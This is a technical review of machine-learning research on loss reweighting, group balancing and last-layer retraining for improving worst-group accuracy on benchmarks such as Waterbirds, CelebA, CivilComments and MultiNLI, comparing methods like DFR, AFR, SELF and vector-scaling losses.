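Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied the early benefit of reweighting by training a small network on two digits with 100 images each and two with 10 each. Without reweighting, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but took until step 183 to separate the two rare ones. With reweighting, it improved on all four together by about step 70.

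In one simplified model of a network, a distinction takes longer to learn when fewer examples show it. If the common classes are R times larger than the rare ones, the distinction between rare classes takes √R times as long to learn as the one between common classes. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class frequency reduce this factor to at most 1.41, however large R is. The features in this model can change freely, so it describes full training better than it describes last-layer retraining.

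### A test for whether a layer has reached the limit

The invariance gives a test that doesn't require fitting an SVM. An engineer can retrain the last layer twice without a regularization penalty, giving the examples different positive weights each time. If the two accuracies differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of the layers hasn't reached the maximum-margin limit, or the data are not separable.

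LaBonte and colleagues' class-balancing experiment is nearly such a test, because sampling a class more often has the same average effect on the gradient as giving it more weight. Half the Waterbirds validation set is about 600 images, far fewer than the 2,048 features, so it is almost certainly separable. Yet class balancing raised worst-group accuracy by more than four points. If the runs with and without balancing used the same features and no weight decay, their layers can't both have been at the maximum margin. The gain on CelebA was much larger, but those data may not have been separable.

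A difference in accuracy shows that at least one of the two classifiers has not reached the limit. But they can also have the same accuracy while both are far from the limit, for example if few test images lie near the boundary.

### Losses that move the limit

Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, proposed a loss whose limit does depend on its settings. Their vector-scaling loss for an example is

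ω log(1 + e^(ι − Δu)),

where ω, ι and Δ can differ between classes. For large u, this is about ω·e^ι·e^(−Δu). The weight ω and the additive term ι only shift the score, so their effect fades. The factor Δ multiplies the score, so its effect grows along with the score.

Let r be the majority's Δ divided by the minority's Δ. Kini and colleagues proved that on separable data, the direction of the lowest-loss classifier of a given length converges, as that length grows, to the solution of a cost-sensitive SVM:

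minimise ‖w‖ subject to u ≥ r for every minority example and u ≥ 1 for every majority example.

They also extended the result to gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Setting r above 1 gives the minority a wider margin. In the two-example case, r = 3 puts the boundary at −0.5, so the minority example is 1.5 away and the majority example is 0.5 away. The table compares this with reweighting, using Δ = 1/3 for the minority and Δ = 1 for the majority. Without any adjustment, the boundary is always at 0, and a negative position favours the minority.

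| Training time t | Boundary with a minority weight of 27 | Boundary with r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.57 | +0.29 |
| 10 | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| 1,000 | −0.18 | −0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.10 | −0.44 |
| limit | 0 | −0.5 |

Early in training, the multiplicative factor hurts the minority. When scores are zero, an example's gradient is proportional to ωΔ, so giving the minority a smaller Δ has the same effect as giving it a smaller weight. Kini and colleagues therefore recommend combining the multiplicative factor with a larger ω or ι for the minority, which helps at the start and doesn't affect the limit. In their simulation with 100 examples, training reached a low error orders of magnitude faster with the combined loss than with the multiplicative factor alone.

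They also gave each group its own factor, Δ, and trained a full ResNet-50 on Waterbirds for 300 epochs. Δ was 0.29 for waterbirds on land and 1 for the largest group, so the corresponding SVM would require about 3.5 times as much margin for waterbirds on land as for the largest group.

| Loss | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 68.1% |
| Additive terms only | 70.1% |
| Multiplicative factors only | 75.4% |
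| Both | 76.7% |

The standard deviations over ten runs were about two points, so the additive terms alone may have had no effect. The theory predicts no effect for very long training, although it covers only linear classifiers.

Larger minority margins can also overcorrect. In the toy version of Waterbirds, the ordinary maximum-margin classifier is already fair. Requiring r = 3 for the minority groups gives the bird a weight of 2 and the background a weight of −1, which puts the majority groups closest to the boundary.

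Noisy data with many features gives a better reason to widen the minority's margin. Lyu and colleagues compared an SVM's scores on training and test examples. In their model, each class's test scores follow a normal curve. The training scores follow the same curve, except that training raises every score below the margin to the margin. In a simulation with a 15% minority, training raised the scores of more than half of the minority examples, so the high error rate on minority test examples did not show in the training scores. They saw the same pattern in frozen image and text features.

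Another way to move the limit is to change how fast the loss falls. The maximum-margin theorem fails for losses with polynomial tails, and Wang and colleagues made use of this failure. Their loss is 1/u^α for large u, apart from a constant shift. With weight c_n on example n, gradient descent converges to the direction that minimises

Σ_n c_n / u_n^α

over all separating classifiers of length 1. Every example affects this limit, and so does every weight. In the two-example case with α = 1, the minority's distance from the boundary is the cube root of c times the majority's, so a weight of 27 again puts the boundary at −0.5.

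Their theorem on test error covers two classes in very high dimensions, where the majority has τ times as many examples as the minority. The classifier is close to a weighted sum of the examples, so each minority example needs a coefficient τ times as large as a majority example's to make up for the smaller number. The coefficient again grows only like the cube root of the weight, so the right weight is about τ³ instead of τ. With that weight, the error on balanced test data goes to zero as the dimension grows, if the classes are far enough apart. Under severe imbalance, the maximum-margin classifier's error stays at least 1/8.

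Wang and colleagues tested the polynomial loss by training full networks on imbalanced CIFAR-10 data and on 2% of CelebA until the networks fitted every training image. The reweighted polynomial loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points of test accuracy. Early stopping improved accuracy with both losses, and the polynomial loss then kept a significant advantage only on CIFAR-10. This would be expected if the polynomial loss helps mainly by preserving the effect of the example weights late in training.

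### The best weights for a retrained last layer

Stromberg and colleagues asked which weights to use when there are more held-out examples than features, but not so many that the number of features can be ignored. In their model, each class is normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, and each class centre is s standard deviations from the midpoint between them. The number of features d and the number of examples n grow together, with d/n fixed below 1. In this limit, they reduced the problem for any convex loss to four equations.

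For the squared loss, ½(u − 1)², they found the minority weight that makes the two classes' error rates equal. Their formula simplifies to

(n_maj − d/2) / (n_min − d/2),

where n_maj and n_min are the class sizes. Inverse frequency would give n_maj/n_min. The formula subtracts half the number of features from each class, because a classifier with many features partly memorises its training examples. This reduces their remaining errors, and therefore their influence on the boundary. The smaller class loses a larger fraction of its influence.

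With 1,000 examples, 100 of them in the minority, the minority weight that makes the two classes' errors equal is 9 when there are very few features, 17 with 100 features and 33 with 150. The formula stops working at 200 features, and beyond that no finite weight makes the errors equal.

However, equal errors don't guarantee the lowest worst-class error. Stromberg and colleagues' proof that the weight is optimal assumes that a larger weight always lowers the minority's error. Solving their equations for the case with 150 features shows that this assumption can fail.

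| Method | Worst-class error, s = 1 | Worst-class error, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 83% | 21.8% |
| Subsampling | 35% | 17.9% |
| Inverse-frequency weight of 9 | 31% | 6.6% |
| Equal-error weight of 33 | 26% | 7.3% |
| Best possible | 16% | 2.3% |

The larger weight helps when the classes overlap heavily but hurts slightly when they are further apart, because it makes the classifier depend too much on a few minority examples. Stromberg and colleagues acknowledge that the best weight is smaller for well-separated classes, but consider this unimportant because errors are small there. An error of 7.3% is not that small, but the two weights give similar errors. Both weights do much better than subsampling, which leaves only 200 examples to fit 150 features.

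These results may not carry over to the logistic loss. The squared loss has a single finite minimum whenever there are enough examples to determine the weights, so reweighting matters even if the data are separable. At s = 2, data with 0.15 features per example are probably separable, so with the logistic loss the effect of either weight would fade as training continues.

Stromberg and colleagues also retrained the last layer of their straight-hair network for CelebA, where 21% of the images are positive, using the squared loss and different numbers of held-out images. They did the same with a network that classified CIFAR-10 images as planes or trucks, where 9% of the images were planes. They set d to the number of directions that explain 99% of the variance, which was 3 for CelebA and 2 for CIFAR-10.

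With 20 CIFAR-10 images, the formula gives a weight of 21.5, compared with 10.1 for inverse frequency. The larger weight clearly improved worst-class accuracy, although such a sample has only one or two planes. On CelebA, the formula's weight also did much better with 20 images. With 1,000 images, the two weights were nearly equal and neither was the best. For deer and horses, the formula has no solution at 20 images. Consistent with this, no weight up to 60 made the two error rates equal.

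The choice of d is the weakest part of the method. The layer had up to 512 inputs, and with d = 512 the formula has no solution even for 1,000 CelebA images. Using d = 3 assumes that the remaining directions don't matter, which is reasonable only if training hardly uses them. With 20 images and at least 128 inputs, a layer trained to convergence by gradient descent would fit every label exactly, and the example weights would have no effect. They did have an effect, so either training stopped before convergence or weight decay in the optimiser prevented an exact fit.

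## If the margin does not explain the gains, what does?

Hill and colleagues propose group balance as a simpler explanation. In their account, retraining raises worst-group accuracy mainly when the groups in the held-out set are closer to equal in size than those in the training set. If so, retraining should gain nothing when both sets have the same group ratio, a prediction that does not follow from the margin explanation.

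### Varying the group ratio

To test the prediction, Hill and colleagues varied the group ratio separately in the training set and the held-out set. They used five ratios between 0.05 and 1.0 for each set, discarding examples to reach them, and kept the classes equal in size and the amount of data in each stage constant. Their baseline was ERM on all the data, so on Waterbirds they compared a network trained on 80% of the data and retrained on the other 20% with one trained on 100%.

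Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set, and it did worse than ERM when the held-out set had a lower ratio. When the ratios were equal, the two methods had similar worst-group accuracy, especially on CivilComments. The pattern was the same with Swin-Tiny on Waterbirds and CelebA.

The result at equal ratios is the strongest evidence against the original hypothesis. If fresh features or the maximum margin gave retraining an advantage of its own, it should have appeared there. But the margin could still partly explain why balance helps. In several of the theories covered earlier, the maximum-margin classifier becomes fairer as the groups become more balanced.

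The experiment also can't separate the effect of balance from that of having more minority examples. With the total fixed, raising the ratio from 0.05 to 1.0 raises the minority's share of each class from 5% to 50%, so the number of minority examples also grows tenfold. The subsampling experiments of Chaudhuri and colleagues are better evidence for balance itself, because subsampling adds no minority examples.

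If the Waterbirds samples came only from the training set, they must have been tiny. That set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so four equal groups can contain at most 224 images. A fifth of that is about 45, and at a ratio of 0.05 only about two of those would come from the minority groups.

Hill and colleagues also report how strongly the worst-group accuracy of retrained networks correlated with that of ERM.

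| Held-out group ratio | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| CelebA | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| CivilComments | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| MultiNLI | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

These correlations are weaker evidence for the explanation than they look. Each column fixes the held-out ratio, so the ratio that varies within it is presumably the training set's. If so, a high correlation means that a retrained layer does better on top of a network trained on better-balanced data. This suggests that retraining doesn't erase the effect of the training set, but the correlation doesn't measure the effect of balancing the held-out set.

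A correlation also ignores any constant gap between two methods. Retraining could beat ERM by 20 points at every ratio, and the correlation would still be 1. If each correlation uses only five points, it has to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only one of the CelebA values does, and none of the MultiNLI values do. Comparing the accuracies directly at each ratio gives much better evidence.

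### Class balancing and the "free lunch"

The "free lunch" experiment balanced only the classes, but this often makes the groups more equal too. Only 15% of the people in CelebA are blond, so giving both labels the same total weight more than triples the share of blond men. The table shows how much class balancing evens out the groups in the validation sets that LaBonte and colleagues used for retraining in 2023. The shares are calculated from the group counts, and the last two columns are worst-group accuracies from their experiments.

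| Dataset | Smallest group's share | After class balancing | If all groups were equal | Class-balanced retraining | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11.1% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 3.0% | 25.0% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments | 4.7% | 18.6% | 25.0% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 0.7% | 0.7% | 16.7% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

On Waterbirds and CivilComments, class balancing made the groups equal or nearly equal in size, and retraining did about as well as DFR. On CelebA and MultiNLI, it left one group very small, and retraining did much worse than DFR. The group-balance explanation predicts this pattern, though four datasets are limited evidence.

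Partial balance can provide much of the benefit. LaBonte and colleagues started with equal groups, then replaced some of the worst group with other examples of the same class. With a quarter of the worst-group examples left, retraining still achieved an average of 67% of the full improvement over ERM without class balancing.

Hill and colleagues attribute the "free lunch" from retraining on CelebA and CivilComments to a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes during ERM by sampling the rarer class more often, which can make worst-group accuracy collapse when the whole network is trained. This left a lot of lost accuracy for retraining to recover.

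Hill and colleagues checked this by combining four versions of ERM with four versions of retraining. Each stage either left the classes unbalanced or balanced them by subsetting (discarding examples from the larger class), upsampling (drawing the rarer class more often) or upweighting (multiplying the rarer class's loss). When neither stage balanced the classes, retraining lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ERM's on all four datasets. On CelebA, ERM with upweighting did very badly, but class-balanced retraining brought it level with the best ERM network. Retraining left the features unchanged, so most of the damage must have been in the last layer.

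Three combinations, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments, beat every ERM baseline by at least one standard deviation. Hill and colleagues suggest the particular examples in the held-out set may have mattered. With 16 combinations per dataset and three seeds each, chance could also produce a few results like these.

Hill and colleagues explain the Waterbirds result by pointing out that LaBonte and colleagues retrained on the validation set, whose groups are better balanced. That explains the 92.6% in the table, but LaBonte and colleagues also found a gain when they held out part of the training set for retraining instead. Class balancing can't have contributed much to that gain. It doubles the share of waterbirds on land to 2.5%, but it cuts the share of landbirds on water from 3.8% to 2.5%, and the background still matches the label in 95% of cases. The ERM baseline also had the same class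 balancing, so I don't think group balance explains the gain. It may be partly noise, since the held-out piece had only about 240 images and there were three runs. LaBonte and colleagues also used an ℓ2 penalty in retraining, which Hill and colleagues did not.

### Balancing groups without group labels

An engineer who doesn't know the groups can still give more weight to examples that the network gets wrong, many of which come from small groups. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) do this in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) trains a network by ERM on 80% of the training data and retrains its last layer on the other 20%, giving example i a weight proportional to

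β_y · e^(−γ p̂_i).

Here p̂_i is the probability that the original network assigns to the correct label, and β_y is one over the number of held-out examples in class y. γ controls how much extra weight the badly predicted examples get. With γ = 0, only the class balancing remains. AFR also penalises the squared distance between the new last layer and the old one, so that the new layer doesn't lose accuracy on the large groups.

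A network that relies on the background will give many waterbirds on land a low p̂. With γ = 4.4, an example with p̂ = 0.1 counts 50 times as much as one from the same class with p̂ = 0.99. On Waterbirds, this setting gives the two minority groups, which make up only 5% of the data, 46% of the total weight between them. AFR's worst-group accuracy was 90.4%, close to DFR's 92.9%, even though AFR used group labels only for tuning.

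AFR did less well on CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 88.3% for DFR. No value of γ came close to balancing the groups, because the network also does relatively badly on blond women, who far outnumber blond men and so receive most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues then trained a small neural network to choose the weights from the original predictions and the class labels, but it couldn't balance the groups either. When they used the true group labels to balance the weights, worst-group accuracy rose to as much as 86%. This is some of the cleanest evidence that group balance explains the gains, because only the weights changed and the features and held-out examples stayed the same.

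On Waterbirds, accuracy changed with γ even without the penalty, so training must have ended before at least some of these layers reached the maximum-margin limit.

Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), from LaBonte and colleagues, uses a small part of the held-out set instead of reweighting all of it. One version selects the examples with the highest loss. Another selects those on which the final network disagrees most with itself at an earlier point in training, so it needs labels only after the selection. SELF then continues training the old last layer on the selected examples, with balanced classes, instead of training a new one. The table shows worst-group accuracy for both versions and for a random selection.

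| Examples chosen by | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Highest loss | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Disagreement with an earlier network | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

The disagreement version came within about three points of DFR on every dataset while using less than 3% of the held-out class labels. Both versions selected more worst-group examples than a random sample would, so Hill and colleagues count SELF as another way of balancing groups.

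But balance can't be the whole explanation for SELF. On CivilComments, choosing the examples with the highest loss increased the worst group's share, yet the result was 18 points worse than choosing at random. LaBonte and colleagues suspect that choosing by loss picks the hardest or noisiest examples, while choosing by disagreement picks uncertain ones. On CelebA, choosing at random beat class-balanced retraining on the whole held-out set by 6.5 points, although random selection doesn't change the group balance on average. That gap is about the size of the standard deviation, so it may not be real.

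Hill and colleagues also suggest that DFR is probably an upper limit for retraining methods that don't use group labels. The MultiNLI results don't quite fit this, since choosing examples by loss scored 72.2% and DFR scored 70.8% in the same experiments.

### When equal groups are not best

MultiNLI is also an exception in the group-ratio experiments, because worst-group accuracy fell as the ratio approached 1.0. Hill and colleagues explain this with the work of Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), who learned the best weights from data in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*. Their method fits a last layer to held-out training examples with equal weights. It then estimates how the loss of each group g in a separate, group-labelled set would change if example i had slightly more weight:

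−∇L_g · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i.

L_g is the group's average loss, ℓ_i is the example's loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. A negative value means that more weight on the example would help the group. The method raises the weights of examples that help the groups with the highest loss, lowers the weights of examples that hurt those groups, and refits the layer. It repeats these steps 50 or 100 times. The fit includes an ℓ2 penalty, partly because example weights may have little effect without one.

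On MultiNLI, this reached 78.5% worst-group accuracy, compared with 74.7% for DFR. On the other three datasets, the two methods were within two points of each other. The best models gave minority groups more total weight than their share of the data, but did not weight all groups equally. The weights also varied widely within each group. When Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the held-out labels, accuracy fell only slightly, and almost all mislabelled minority examples in Waterbirds got weights near zero.

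The two methods used different held-out data, so the weights may not explain the whole difference on MultiNLI. Still, the results suggest that equal groups are a good default but not optimal. Some groups are harder to classify than others, and some examples are more useful.

The method of balancing the data also matters. LaBonte and colleagues found in their 2024 experiments on full training that subsetting the classes hurt performance on Waterbirds but improved it on CelebA. On Waterbirds, shrinking the landbird class to match the waterbird class cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. On CelebA, subsetting discards only people who aren't blond, so it keeps every blond man.

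Their compromise, mixture balancing, discards part of the larger class to reach a milder imbalance, such as 2 to 1, and then draws both classes equally often. The network sees more of the larger class than with subsetting and repeats the smaller one less than with upsampling. The best mixtures reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on Waterbirds and 77.6% on CivilComments, higher than any of the three standard methods. On CelebA, subsetting alone was still best, at 74.1%. Zhang concludes in the thesis that mixture balancing consistently improves worst-group accuracy. This is true compared with upsampling and upweighting, but not compared with subsetting on CelebA.

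An engineer without group labels can choose the mixture using worst-class accuracy. In these experiments, that led to the same choice as worst-group accuracy on all three datasets.

Balancing the data can fail even when the groups are known. When Hill and colleagues balanced the groups during full training, upsampling and upweighting still made worst-group accuracy collapse on CelebA and CivilComments. Even in last-layer retraining on CelebA, subsetting the groups consistently beat the other two methods. All three methods give the same group balance on average, so the balance alone doesn't determine the result. Possible reasons are that example weights lose their effect as training continues on separable data, and that the model overfits to the few blond men in CelebA.

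### How balance changes the classifier

Hill and colleagues do not explain how a better group ratio shifts weight from spurious features to core ones. Part of the answer comes from the four-point dataset, where the background weight settles at 1.50 when the ratio is 0.05 and at zero when the groups are equal.

In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues found that real features usually vary more in a class's minority group than in its majority group, even when the classes are balanced. They measured the variance along each group's most variable direction. The class with the largest difference in variance between its groups usually also had the largest accuracy gap between them. If minority examples are more spread out, training on equal numbers from each group won't necessarily give equal accuracy. The link between variance and accuracy is only a correlation, though, and the group with the largest variance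 did not always have the lowest accuracy.

Three 2026 papers are relevant, although none repeats the group-ratio experiment. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) provides evidence that balance matters. It identifies likely minority examples without group labels and uses them to rebalance training, which raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using true group labels gives 85.8%, so the method achieves about four-fifths of that gain without them.

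The other two show that a last layer can also be improved without balancing the groups. Holstege and colleagues improved worst-group accuracy by whitening the features, which leaves the group sizes unchanged. In their simulation with 1,000 examples, the spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. Whitening still gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer noise features than examples.

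In *ProME*, Wang and colleagues found that the features matter too. A saved version of a network with low worst-group accuracy before retraining can still be a good choice afterwards, because its features may be better than that accuracy suggests. This fits the high correlations in the group-ratio experiments, if those correlations do reflect the balance of the training set.

A more direct test of the mechanism would be to swap the backgrounds of test images and measure how much the retrained layer's scores change at each group ratio. Hill and colleagues measured only accuracy, which can improve either because the layer relies less on the background or because it makes better use of the bird.
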